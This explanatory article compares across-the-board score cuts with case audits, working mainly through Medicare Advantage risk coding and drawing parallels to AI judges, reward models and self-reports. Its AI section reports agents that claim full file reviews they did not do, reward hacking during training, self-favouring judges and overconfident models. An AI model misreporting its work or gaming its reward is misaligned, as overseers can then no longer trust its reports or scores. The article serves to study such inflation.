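# Correcting inflated scores: uniform deflation or audits of individual cases

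## What are inflated scores, and what are the two ways of correcting them?

An inflated score is higher than a careful check of the same case would give. Scores become inflated when those being assessed benefit from a high score, or when the scoring method itself is biased upwards. American health insurers, for example, report how ill their customers are to the government, which pays them more for sicker ones. AI systems report to users how much of a task they have finished, and other AI systems often grade the result.

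An overseer who suspects that scores are inflated can deflate them all uniformly or audit individual cases. Uniform deflation cuts every score by the same amount or percentage, based on an estimate of average inflation. A case audit checks one scored case against better evidence and corrects its score. Deflation takes little work, but it lowers everyone's scores, including those of people who never inflated anything. Audits take time and expertise, and they correct only the cases that someone checks.

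### What each correction removes

Suppose that several parties report scores to the overseer. Each report splits into four parts:

reported score = true score + average inflation + the party's own deviation from that average + noise

Average inflation is the same number for every party. A party's deviation is positive if it inflates more than average and negative if it inflates less, so the deviations add up to zero across all parties. Noise is error with no consistent direction, and averaging over more cases reduces it. Uniform deflation removes only average inflation, so each party keeps its own deviation even if the overseer estimates the average perfectly.

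Take three parties, A, B and C, who each deserve a score of 1.00. A reports 1.00, B reports 1.06 and C reports 1.20. The overseer divides every report by the mean, 1.087.

| Party | Deserved | Reported | After uniform deflation | After an audit of C alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.920 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.975 | 1.06 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.104 | 1.00 |
| Total | 3.00 | 3.26 | 3.00 | 3.06 |

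Uniform deflation corrects the total but leaves each party's score wrong. A reported honestly and loses 8 percent. B inflated its score a little and still ends up below its correct score. C keeps about half of its unearned gain, and its score is still 1.2 times A's because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ratios between them.

Auditing only C corrects the largest error and harms nobody, but it leaves B at 1.06, so the total is still 2 percent too high. It also requires the overseer to know which case to audit. Auditing one of the three at random would remove, on average, 0.087 of the 0.26 of inflation.

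### Measuring and rewarding

How much these leftover errors matter depends on what the score is for. If the score is used only for measurement, deflation is good enough for someone who needs the total, and someone who needs only to know how the cases rank may need no correction.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of inflated scores. The researchers had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. On the 87 conjectures that passed the researchers' checks, the mean stated probability was 0.617, but the model solved only 9, a rate of 0.103. The inflation hardly matters for deciding which problem to try first, because about 71 percent of the time, a conjecture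 the model solved had received a higher probability than one it failed to solve.

Multiplying every stated probability by 0.167 would bring the average down to the true rate, but the individual numbers would still be wrong. For the 42 conjectures that the model rated between 0.50 and 0.59, the deflated figure would be about 0.09, which is too high, since the model solved 5% of them. For the 8 that it rated between 0.80 and 0.89, the deflated figure would be about 0.14, which is too low, since it solved 3 of them. Eight problems is a tiny sample, but the table above shows the same pattern of a correct average with errors in both directions.

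Other scores determine rewards, such as how much money a party receives or which behaviour a training process strengthens. Correcting these scores must also change what the party does next. Deflation can correct the measurement perfectly and still fail to do this. After the cut, C still earns more than A, and A has learned that it loses 8 percent even when it is honest.

### How Medicare Advantage plans gain from higher scores

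Medicare is the public health insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans. In traditional Medicare the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, while in Medicare Advantage (MA) it pays private plans a fixed monthly sum to cover each enrollee's care. MedPAC is the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a chapter in its yearly report, puts MA enrolment at 34.9 million in 2025, or 55 percent of those eligible, and projects payments of $615 billion for 2026.

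The monthly payment is a base rate multiplied by the enrollee's risk score. The base rate depends on the plan's bid and on a county ceiling called the benchmark. The risk score is an index of expected cost, where 1.0 represents a person with average spending in traditional Medicare. Johnson (2026) calculates an example score in *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level*. A 74-year-old woman who lives at home and receives no Medicaid benefits starts with 0.395. Diabetes with chronic complications adds 0.166 and vascular disease with complications adds 0.455, for a score of 1.016.

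The government already knows a patient's age and sex, but the plan reports the diagnoses, and each one that counts raises the plan's payment. In MedPAC's illustration, a plan received $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes. If his record also showed vascular disease, the plan received $11,630, though his health is the same whether or not the disease is recorded.

Plans have ways to record more diagnoses. They send enrollees health questionnaires, and they run chart reviews, in which staff or software search old medical records for conditions that the doctor did not report. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, found that chart reviews raised payments for one in six MA enrollees by adding diagnoses that appeared on no record of a visit. Competition also encourages plans to record more. Johnson compares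 two plans with identical enrollees, where one plan records more diagnoses and the other records fewer. Their average scores are 1.085 and 1.035. On a benchmark of $1,000, the first plan receives a rebate of $120 and the second receives $88. Plans spend most of their rebates on extra benefits, which attract customers.

Johnson also distinguishes noise from deviation by their practical effects. A risk score will overpredict costs for some people and underpredict them for others, which does no harm as long as the errors balance within each plan. When errors run in the same direction across a whole plan, they don't balance, and a plan whose scores are too high gains an advantage over its competitors.

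Some of the added diagnoses are false. Federal inspectors found plans reporting an acute stroke for patients who had only had a stroke in the past. A past stroke does not raise the payment. Other added diagnoses are true, as in KFF's hypothetical example of Mr. Smith, a 73-year-old with diabetes and heart failure, for whom a plan receives $10,943 a year. A chart review then shows that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, and the payment rises to $12,911.

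The government still overpays for him because of how the prices are set. The risk model's dollar values come from the records of traditional Medicare, which mostly pays by the procedure, so doctors have little reason to list every condition. MedPAC explains that the model then attributes the cost of treating an unlisted illness to whatever the records do list, which makes those prices too high. A plan that lists every condition receives these high prices for more conditions.

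This complicates the phrase "true score", which the example of A, B and C took for granted. Mr. Smith's higher score is correct according to his medical record, and an auditor would confirm it, but it is inflated compared with the score he would have had in traditional Medicare. The size of this gap across all enrollees is called coding intensity. MedPAC projects it at about 10 percent for 2026, or about 4 percent ($22 billion) after the cut that the law requires. The figure includes the effects of both fuller records and fraud, which MedPAC considers often impossible to separate with the available data. Even a thorough audit against medical records can remove only the inflation caused by false diagnoses, while a cut can remove both kinds without anyone having to tell them apart.

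### Judges, reward models and self-reports

AI supplies inflated scores of three sorts, and they go wrong in somewhat different ways.

An AI judge is a language model that grades outputs, usually in place of human graders. Researchers compare its verdicts with gold labels, which are trusted verdicts from a careful human or a reliable test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's average score can be too high or too low. If a judge passes 30 percent of wrong answers and fails 10 percent of right ones, it will pass 54 percent of answers when 40 percent are right, but only 84 percent when 90 percent are right. Such errors therefore mostly inflate the scores of weak models.

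Judges may also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all the answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Because this compares rankings of the same answer, a model that writes good answers isn't mistaken for a biased one. All eight judges showed the bias, but its size varied a good deal, so in the terms used above, the deviation around the average is sizeable.

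The finding may not apply to every task. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of written prose, which removes style from the comparison. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source. But when the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own, its score rose, whether or not the judge had made it.

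A reward model is a model trained to score another model's outputs, typically on records of which of two answers people preferred. Its scores steer reinforcement learning. The model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from where it started. In the standard set-up, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use, the ideal end point of this process has a simple form:

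new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is 0.5, an answer whose score is 0.35 too high becomes twice as likely as it should be relative to other answers.

The scores are wrong partly because reward models learn to rely on surface features that accompanied quality in their training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found that all of them scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. The models also scored text higher or lower depending on how closely it resembled the style of particular language models. The best-known bias is towards long answers. An older model in the test did reward verbosity, but several newer ones penalised it, apparently because their makers had overcorrected. An overseer who assumed that long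 answers always score too high would now often be wrong.

Optimisation makes inflation worse, because training favours answers that the scorer overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example. A model produces two ordinary answers 49 percent of the time each and an odd one 2 percent of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a spurious component in the reward gives the odd answer the highest score. A spot check before training would find little wrong, since the better of the two common answers also scores higher and the odd one rarely appears. Training then makes the odd answer more common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that in real systems the score can keep rising after actual quality has stalled and begun to fall. An estimate of average inflation made before training is then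 out of date.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same constant everywhere still ranks every output correctly. Subtracting the constant makes the reward more accurate as a measurement but doesn't change which outputs it favors. More targeted corrections can also go wrong. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length from a reward, the trained model's answers became shorter, but they also became overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Checking only for length would have missed these problems.

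An AI self-report is a model's statement about its own work or chances, like the probabilities that Khaitan and colleagues collected. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared the models' final reports with logs of what they had opened. In 67.9 percent of runs, the model left at least one file untouched. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the report either claimed a full review or did not mention the untouched files, with the rate ranging from 59 to 96 percent across models. The test was lenient because reading one distinctive line of a file counted as touching it.

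Models also differ in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an OpenAI model stated about 98 out of 100 confidence in its answers but was right about 82 percent of the time, while an Anthropic model's confidence was close to its accuracy on the version of the test without buried evidence. Lowering both models' confidence scores by the same amount would either leave the OpenAI model overconfident or make the Anthropic model look worse than it is.

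Another AI can be an unreliable auditor of a model's self-reports. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tend to agree with the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples do not. A log of the files a model opened is better evidence of what it did.

### Why Medicare is a useful comparison

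The US government has applied both corrections to the same scores. Since 2010 the law has required it to cut Medicare Advantage risk scores across the board, and its Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audits check the diagnoses behind those scores against medical records. This record is longer than any yet available in AI, and researchers can use it to compare the two methods on the same plans and the same kind of inflation, with large sums at stake and traditional Medicare as an outside baseline.

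The likeness to insurers is closest for self-reports, where the party that benefits from a high score also supplies it. It is looser for reward models. An insurer raises its scores on purpose, with staff and software that it pays for, but a model in training can raise its scores without intending to, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. Insurers also adapt more slowly, from one payment year to the next, while the model that Lamparth and colleagues trained had replaced length with overconfidence within 600 training steps.

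## What does an across-the-board cut do to risk scores in Medicare, and whom does it penalise?

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, makes the cut by multiplying each Medicare Advantage enrollee's risk score by 0.941, whichever plan the enrollee has joined. In KFF's example, Mr. Smith's age, sex, diabetes and heart failure add up to a score of 1.034. CMS divides this by 1.067, a factor that keeps the average score at 1 from year to year, and then takes off 5.9 percent, which leaves 0.912. On a base rate of $12,000, the plan receives $10,943 for the year, instead of the $11,629 it would have received without the cut.

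The cut therefore reduces the payment for Mr. Smith by $686 if the plan records his illnesses exactly as traditional Medicare would have. If the plan also finds his obesity in an old chart, the reduction is $810, but the plan still receives $12,911. That is $1,282 more than it would have received with no cut and no chart review.

### From 3.41 to 5.9 percent

CMS took 3.41 percent off every score from 2010 to 2013, according to a letter from MedPAC (2026). Legislation then set a minimum cut of about 4.9 percent for 2014, which rose gradually to about 5.9 percent in 2018. It stays at that level until the government builds a risk model from MA plans' own data on diagnoses, costs and use of care. CMS may cut by more than the minimum but never has, and it proposed 5.9 percent again for 2027.

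Coding intensity, the inflation that the cut is supposed to remove, has changed in the meantime. MedPAC puts it at about 8 percent in 2016, 17 percent in 2023 and 14 percent in 2024, and projects 10 percent for 2026. A cut of 5.9 percent offsets coding intensity of 6.3 percent, because 1 / 0.941 = 1.063. According to KFF's account of these estimates, the uncorrected part grew from 2 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2023, then began to fall. MedPAC estimates that the extra payments from 2007 to 2026 total $233 billion.

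The recent fall comes mostly from V28, a new risk model that CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026. Under V28, CMS no longer pays for some of the diagnoses that plans record far more often than traditional Medicare does. The across-the-board cut did not contribute to the fall, because it has been the same since 2018.

### How MedPAC estimates coding intensity

The right size for the cut depends on the average score that MA enrollees would have had in traditional Medicare, which nobody can observe. MedPAC infers it from people in traditional Medicare. Its method, which Kronick and Chua developed in 2021, assumes that two large populations with the same mix of ages, sexes and circumstances have about the same amount of illness. If MA scores are higher than that mix predicts, MedPAC attributes the whole excess to coding.

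For 2024, MedPAC first excludes people who are too new to Medicare to have a score based on diagnoses. It sorts the rest into four groups: residents of institutions, and people outside institutions who receive full, partial or no benefits from Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. It then compares average risk scores in MA and traditional Medicare within each group. People with no Medicaid benefits, for example, averaged 1.067 in MA and 0.950 in traditional Medicare. Weighting the group averages by MA's mix of the four groups gives overall averages of 1.186 for MA and 1.028 for traditional Medicare, a ratio of 1.153.

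Part of that gap might exist because MA enrollees are older, or differ in some other way that makes them costlier. To allow for this, MedPAC builds a second risk model that ignores diagnoses. It predicts spending from age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status, with a separate value for each of 96 combinations, and no plan can raise this score by recording more illness. On the second model MA enrollees averaged 1.004 and people in traditional Medicare averaged 1.005, so by this measure the two populations should cost almost the same. Coding intensity is the first ratio divided by the second:

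coding intensity = (1.186 / 1.028) ÷ (1.004 / 1.005) = 1.153 ÷ 0.999 = 1.154

Scores based on diagnoses were therefore 15.4 percent too high. New enrollees, whose scores cannot reflect coding, make up 4.4 percent of the weighted total and lower the average excess to 14.7 percent. Patients with kidney failure, whom MedPAC analyses separately, lower it further, to the published figure of about 14 percent.

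Risk scores for 2025 and 2026 are not yet available, so MedPAC projects them. It starts from the 14.7 percent, adds 0.7 points a year for the growth in coding it saw between 2023 and 2024, and subtracts 2.9 points a year for the introduction of V28. That gives 12.5 percent for 2025 and 10.3 percent for 2026.

The cut and the estimate use different denominators. CMS takes 5.9 percent off the MA score, which is already inflated, while MedPAC expresses inflation as a percentage of the traditional Medicare score. On MedPAC's scale the cut is therefore worth slightly more than its nominal size:

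1.10 × 5.9% ≈ 6.5%

Subtracting 6.5 from 10 leaves 3.5 percent, or 3.8 percent using the unrounded 10.3. The cut isn't quite across the board, since CMS does not apply it to patients on dialysis. Including them brings the remainder to about 4 percent, or $22 billion in 2026. To remove all of the inflation, CMS would have to cut scores by 1 − 1/1.103, or 9.3 percent. In 2024 the necessary cut would have been 12.8 percent.

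### The dispute over the baseline

All of this assumes that MA enrollees are no sicker than demographically similar people in traditional Medicare, an assumption MedPAC (2026) lists as a limitation in a conference presentation of the method. If MA enrollees were just 3 percent sicker, coding intensity in 2024 would have been 11.4 percent instead of 14.7, and the cut needed to offset it would have been 10.2 percent instead of 12.8.

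MedPAC tested the assumption by adding race and the original reason for a person's Medicare entitlement to its demographic model. This changed its estimates by less than one percentage point, and adding race raised them. Stronger evidence comes from laboratory results, which don't depend on what a plan chooses to report. MedPAC describes a study by Oseran and colleagues (2025) that used medical records and lab data, adjusted for age and sex, to compare how common several conditions are. Obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in MA than in traditional Medicare. But another study found that plans reported obesity 96 percent more often, and stage 3 kidney disease 56 percent more often, than traditional Medicare did. For these conditions, the gap seems to come from differences in reporting. Diabetes was an exception, because the lab data also showed it to be more common in MA.

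Industry groups object that MedPAC's estimates of coding's impact changed when it changed its method. MedPAC used to follow matched cohorts of enrollees over time, and it adopted the demographic comparison in 2023. The Healthcare Leadership Council, an industry coalition, complains that the new method doubled the estimates for recent years. In slides, MedPAC (2023) estimated the impact for 2021 at 10.8 percent using the original cohort method and 13.2 percent using the same method adjusted for more characteristics. MedPAC says the demographic method produces results much like those of the revised cohort method.

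A revision from 10.8 to 13.2 percent is an increase of less than a quarter, but it has a much larger proportional effect on the disputed figure, which is what remains after the cut. With the 5.9 percent taken off, the remainder rises from 4.3 to 6.5 percent, an increase of half. The same revision can therefore be described as a wild swing in the overpayment by critics and as a modest refinement by defenders.

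Federal officials have disputed the estimates. In its rate announcement for 2023, CMS called the legal minimum "sufficient to reflect the differences in coding patterns" that its own annual analysis had found, as quoted in Better Medicare Alliance's *Coding Practices and Adjustments in Medicare Advantage* (2022), a fact sheet from a group that insurers support. CMS kept to the minimum again for 2026. *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), from the insurers' trade association, AHIP, treats that decision as a refutation of MedPAC's figure, then 16 percent.

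In January 2026, Albanese and colleagues at CMS published an analysis that applied V28 to data from 2022, four years before it was fully in force. They found that inflation of only 1.5 to 2 percent would have remained after the cut. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for Better Medicare Alliance, compared this with MedPAC's figure of 10 percent and concluded that the problem was much smaller than MedPAC represents.

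But the two figures assume different risk models. MedPAC's 10 percent was its estimate for 2022 under the model CMS was using that year, and KFF reports that the CMS staff's analysis also gives 10 percent under that model. If so, the minimum was far too small at about the time CMS said it was sufficient. The lower figure is an estimate for V28 that assumes nobody would have changed their behaviour in response. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, point out that insurers probably would have, so the estimate likely overstates the model's real effect.

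Michael Chernew, then MedPAC's chair, and his colleagues replied that the estimates from CMS and MedPAC are largely consistent, as Ippolito recounts in a Health Affairs podcast (2026). The arithmetic supports this, since adding MedPAC's 0.7 points of growth a year for four years to the 2022 figure of 1.5 to 2 percent gives 4.3 to 4.8 percent for 2026, slightly above MedPAC's own projection. The dispute has continued, and in September 2026 Chernew's successor, Amol Navathe, defended the estimates in person at a Better Medicare Alliance event, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*.

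The size of MedPAC's revisions to its projections gives insurers a better argument. In March 2025 it projected coding intensity of 16.4 percent for that year. A year later, using actual V28 scores, it lowered the figure to 12.5 percent. About half of the change came from V28 working better than expected, and most of the rest came from slower growth in coding. CMS has to announce a cut before the payment year begins. If it had based a 2025 cut on the first projection, it would have reduced every score by 14.1 percent when 11.1 percent was enough.

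Other researchers' estimates also differ from MedPAC's, but they are higher, whereas insurers would like lower ones. MedPAC's review includes two for 2021. Kronick and colleagues applied the demographic method to scores they derived from plans' records of visits and found 17.4 percent. Jacobs and Layton followed people as they switched from traditional Medicare into MA and found 18.6 percent. The last column below gives the cut that would cancel each estimate, calculated as 1 − 1/(1 + coding intensity).

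| Estimate for 2021 | Coding intensity | Cut needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| MedPAC, original cohorts | 10.8% | 9.7% |
| MedPAC, revised cohorts | 13.2% | 11.7% |
| Kronick and colleagues | 17.4% | 14.8% |
| Jacobs and Layton | 18.6% | 15.7% |

At 2026 payment levels, each percentage point is worth more than $5 billion, so the choice of method is worth tens of billions. But all of these estimates imply that the 5.9 percent cut was too small in 2021.

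In its proposals for 2027, CMS wrote that it would not need to adjust for coding differences if it built the risk model from MA plans' records instead of traditional Medicare's. Matthew Fiedler (2026), an economist at the Brookings Institution, replied that the adjustment would still be necessary, because base rates come from spending in traditional Medicare per unit of risk score. Suppose everyone costs $1,000 a month, and a model built on MA records gives MA enrollees an average score of 1.0. People in traditional Medicare are just as ill, but their less complete records give them an average of only 0.9. Spending per unit of risk score is then $1,000 / 0.9, or $1,111, so even with the new model a plan collects $1,111 a month for an average enrollee who costs $1,000.

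### Who loses and who keeps a gain

MedPAC also calculated 2024 coding intensity for each MA organisation with at least 25,000 enrollees in its analysis. About half coded below the level that the cut allows for, so they lost money from it. These organisations tend to be small and together have only 16 percent of enrollees. The other half, with 84 percent of enrollees, still gained from their coding after the cut.

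The ten largest organisations cover 81 percent of enrollees, and their risk scores ranged from about 8 percent below traditional Medicare's level to about 20 percent above it. For eight of the ten, the excess over traditional Medicare was at least 5 percentage points larger than the cut. Across the industry, eight organisations averaged more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare.

The 12.8 percent cut that would have removed the average inflation in 2024 would have treated low coders worse than the smaller cut actually made. The table shows the effects of both cuts. Each entry compares an organisation's final scores with those its enrollees would have had in traditional Medicare.

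| Coding relative to traditional Medicare | After the 5.9% cut | After a 12.8% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 8% below | −13.4% | −19.8% |
| The same | −5.9% | −12.8% |
| 14.7% above (the average) | +7.9% | 0.0% |
| 20% above | +12.9% | +4.6% |

The larger cut brings the average excess in scores to zero. But it takes more than twice as much as the smaller cut from an organisation that codes exactly as traditional Medicare does, and still leaves an organisation at the top of the range with scores 4.6 percent too high. MedPAC draws the same conclusion and says a fairer policy would cut the highest coders' scores by more, though that raises difficulties about how to measure each insurer.

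### Do other methods find the same spread?

MedPAC's assumption that MA enrollees are about as ill as their counterparts in traditional Medicare may well hold across tens of millions of people, but it is riskier for a single insurer. One insurer may attract unusually healthy members, and MedPAC's method would then wrongly attribute their low risk scores to restrained coding. In *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025), Curto and colleagues avoid this problem by using death rates, which a plan cannot raise by adding diagnoses to a record. They infer from mortality how ill each plan's members really are, then estimate how much of the plan's risk score comes from coding.

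The data are from 2014, when the cut was 4.9 percent. Coding intensity averaged 8.4 percent and ranged from 3.4 to 12.7 percent among the eight largest insurers. Among the twenty largest contracts (the agreements under which insurers run their plans), the range was 1.1 to 22.2 percent. About 68 percent of enrollees were in contracts with coding intensity above the cut. MedPAC's comparable figure for ten years later is 84 percent, but it counts by organisation and uses a different method, so the two figures are only a rough guide to the trend.

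Kronick and colleagues, in *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025), compared 2021 risk scores in 697 contracts from 193 insurers with those in traditional Medicare. The average Medicare Advantage score was 1.26, which was 0.19 higher than the 1.07 average for a comparable group in traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth Group's scores were an estimated 0.28 higher than they would have been under traditional Medicare's coding, while Kaiser Permanente coded only slightly more intensely than traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth received $13.9 billion, or 42 percent, of an estimated $33 billion in extra payments that year.

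Kronick and colleagues acknowledge that health differences between MA and traditional Medicare enrollees may have affected their results, a weakness the mortality method is meant to avoid. The two studies also cover different years and measure different units, but in both, the gaps between insurers are about as large as the average.

### What the leftover gain does to competition

Small differences in risk scores turn into large differences in what plans can offer. MedPAC illustrates this with three hypothetical plans that cover the same people at the same cost, $900 per member per month. Plans A and Z record diagnoses with ordinary effort and each have an average risk score of 0.97. Plan B searches harder for diagnoses and has a score of 1.03. A and B both have a quality rating of 3.5 stars, while Z has the maximum of 5, which gives it a higher benchmark and a larger share of any savings.

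For plan A, the $952 benchmark times 0.97 is $923. That is $23 above its costs, and the government returns 65 percent of the difference as a rebate of $15. For plan B, $952 times 1.03 is $981, which is $81 above the same costs and yields a rebate of $52. A 6 percent difference in scores makes the rebate three and a half times as large because the rebate depends on the narrow margin between benchmark and cost. Plan Z, with the best possible quality rating, gets a rebate of $49, so recording more diagnoses is worth more to a plan than earning that rating.

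The same leverage hurts honest plans when CMS cuts every plan's scores. Suppose CMS cut all three plans' scores by a further 3 percent while their costs and bids stayed the same.

| Plan | Quality | Risk score | Monthly rebate | Rebate after a further 3% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 stars | 0.97 | $15 | $0 |
| B | 3.5 stars | 1.03 | $52 | $33 |
| Z | 5 stars | 0.97 | $49 | $29 |

Plan A's benchmark falls to $896, below its costs, so it loses its rebate and has to charge members a premium of about $4 a month. Plan B still has $33 a month to spend on dental care or lower fees. Plans could offset some of the loss by lowering their bids, and MedPAC notes that they have done so after past payment reductions. But both A and B could do this, and B would start from a better position.

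Extra benefits are the main reason people choose Medicare Advantage, and the plan that codes most aggressively can offer the most of them. "This creates irresistible incentives to play the game," the MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran said, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts to Curb Costs*. A plan that would prefer to compete on cost or quality may have to code aggressively to keep up. A uniform cut does nothing to protect plans that resist this incentive, though how much of the incentive remains after any correction is a separate calculation.

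Members of MA plans can also end up paying for a cut, because insurers can respond to lower payments from CMS by trimming benefits or raising members' costs. KFF reports that insurers passed on between 17 and 24 percent of the expected reduction during the first two years of V28, while earlier research on other payment changes found about half. If CMS cuts too little, everyone who pays Medicare's premium for doctors' services bears part of the cost. MedPAC estimates that the full $76 billion by which MA payments exceed traditional Medicare's costs adds $14.61 a month to that premium. Coding's proportional share is about $4. People in traditional Medicare pay this too, but receive none of the extra benefits that MA plans offer.

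### The case for cutting everyone

The cut has still saved Medicare a great deal of money on inflated scores, at very little cost. In 2026 it removes about 6.5 of the 10 points. CMS needs no medical records or inspectors, and because it makes the correction before it pays the plans, it has nothing to recover afterwards. It also doesn't have to show that anyone did anything wrong, which it could not do for a true diagnosis like Mr. Smith's obesity.

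A uniform cut is also difficult to evade, because an insurer cannot escape a 5.9 percent cut by filing different paperwork. By contrast, from 2027 CMS will stop counting diagnoses from chart reviews that plans cannot link to a visit. It expects this to lower payments by 1.5 percent, but KFF warns that the saving may be smaller if insurers put more effort into linking the reviews to visits. In Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*, Fiedler argues that rules about which diagnoses count create compliance costs, and that whether the rules are worth it depends partly on how much of the lost money insurers recapture. He says a larger uniform cut could reduce the effect of coding without those costs. He also thinks the present cut is probably too small. CMS's projections imply that the coding gap will shrink by 2.4 points in 2027, which is less than the 4 points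 that MedPAC expects to remain in 2026.

The main argument against a uniform cut is that it is unfair to insurers that code low, and how strong that argument is depends on why they do. An insurer that codes 8 percent below traditional Medicare may be scrupulous. It may also have healthier members than the demographic method assumes, in which case its scores are right and the cut underpays it. Or it may keep poor records. *Policy brief*, an article on AI tools that write doctors' notes, observes that clinicians often leave out long-standing conditions or the detail that coding rules require. A rise in recorded diagnoses can therefore simply mean that the notes have become more complete.

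Traditional Medicare's records are incomplete. If an insurer's members are equally ill but its scores are well below traditional Medicare's, it must be missing conditions that its members have. An across-the-board cut still costs this insurer money, but the loss is not just a penalty for honesty, because its own poor records cause some of the shortfall. It could recover part of it by keeping better records, without adding false diagnoses.

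The claim of unfairness is stronger for an insurer like Kaiser Permanente, which codes close to traditional Medicare's level. The base rates and the risk model fit such an insurer without correction, but the cut still lowers its risk scores by 5.9 percent to offset other insurers' more intensive coding. If it responds by recording more diagnoses, its scores will move closer to its competitors' and further from traditional Medicare's, and MedPAC's next estimate of average coding intensity will be higher.

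## What have audits of individual diagnoses found and recovered?

A uniform cut takes the same share from Kaiser Permanente as from an insurer that reports illnesses its members don't have. The RADV audits that CMS runs alongside the cut correct each plan's scores against that plan's own medical records. The audits come after payment because CMS doesn't check diagnoses before paying plans. *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage* (2023), the final rule on these audits, describes them as CMS's main way of correcting payments for diagnoses that medical records do not support. CMS has run them in some form since 1999 and has recovered very little.

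### How an audit works

CMS has traditionally audited about 5 percent of contracts a year, favouring those where it expects more errors. Under the method it published in 2012, it draws up to 201 enrollees from each contract. They must have belonged to the contract for the whole year in which doctors recorded the diagnoses and have at least one diagnosis that raised the payment. People in hospice care or with kidney failure are not eligible. CMS ranks eligible enrollees by risk score, divides the ranking into thirds and picks 67 people at random from each.

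The plan then has to obtain records from hospitals and doctors for each diagnosis under audit. One valid record is enough to support a diagnosis. CMS's coders read the records the plan sends, remove the diagnoses that no record supports, and recompute the risk score and the payment.

Johnson's example of the 74-year-old woman shows how much one diagnosis can change a payment. Her score of 1.016 includes 0.455 for vascular disease with complications. If the coders find no record of vascular disease, her score falls to 0.561. With the same $12,000 base rate and adjustments used for Mr. Smith, CMS's payment for her falls from $10,752 to $5,937, so the plan owes CMS $4,815.

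The coders may also find an illness that the plan failed to report. In some circumstances CMS counts it, which reduces what the plan owes. A plan that disagrees with the findings can appeal through three levels of review.

### What CMS has recovered

At first CMS used the audits mainly to teach plans to report accurately, and it recovered nothing for 2004 to 2006. For 2007 it audited 37 contracts, 5 in a pilot and 32 in a second round. It checked the records of 7,437 enrollees and recovered $13.7 million, or about $1,840 per enrollee. The total was small because CMS collected only for the people in the samples and let the plans keep any other overpayments.

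CMS conducted no audits for 2008 to 2010. Of its 90 audits for 2011 to 2013, 71 found net overpayments. If missed diagnoses had been worth as much as unsupported ones, about 45 would have shown a net overpayment by chance, so the errors clearly favoured the plans. In a CMS memo to insurers, *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits*, Ferraina (2026) puts the overpayment rates for those years at 5 to 8 percent.

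In comments on the 2023 rule, insurers objected that the audits are one-sided. An audit can reduce what a plan owes to zero, but it can never result in CMS paying the plan, even if the plan reported too few diagnoses overall. The samples also leave out people with no diagnosis that raises payment, although a plan may have overlooked an illness in some of them. CMS replied that plans can report missed diagnoses until a fixed deadline, and that the audits are not meant to reopen it.

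The objection has some force for measuring inflation. In a separate national estimate for 2019, CMS found more than $15 billion in overpayments, nearly 7 percent of all payments to plans, and $8 billion in underpayments, for a net error of about 3 percent. Ferraina cites more recent federal estimates of about $17 billion a year in overpayments for unsupported diagnoses, and says the last significant recovery under RADV was for 2007.

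### From a sample to a whole contract

Extrapolation would greatly change the amount CMS recovers. CMS would apply the error it found in the sample to everyone eligible for the sample, instead of collecting only for the people whose records it checked.

Suppose a contract has 40,000 eligible enrollees and auditors check a sample of 201. They find an average overpayment of $50 per person in the third with the lowest risk scores, $200 in the middle third and $650 in the highest, for an overall average of $300. Without extrapolation, the plan repays only the overpayments in the sample, 201 × $300, or $60,300. If the average is extrapolated to all eligible enrollees, the plan repays 40,000 × $300, or $12 million.

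The larger figure is uncertain, because most people in the sample will have no error and a few will have big ones. If the errors within each third have a standard deviation of $1,200, the 99 percent confidence interval that CMS's 2012 method calls for is:

$300 ± 2.576 × $1,200 / √201 = $300 ± $218

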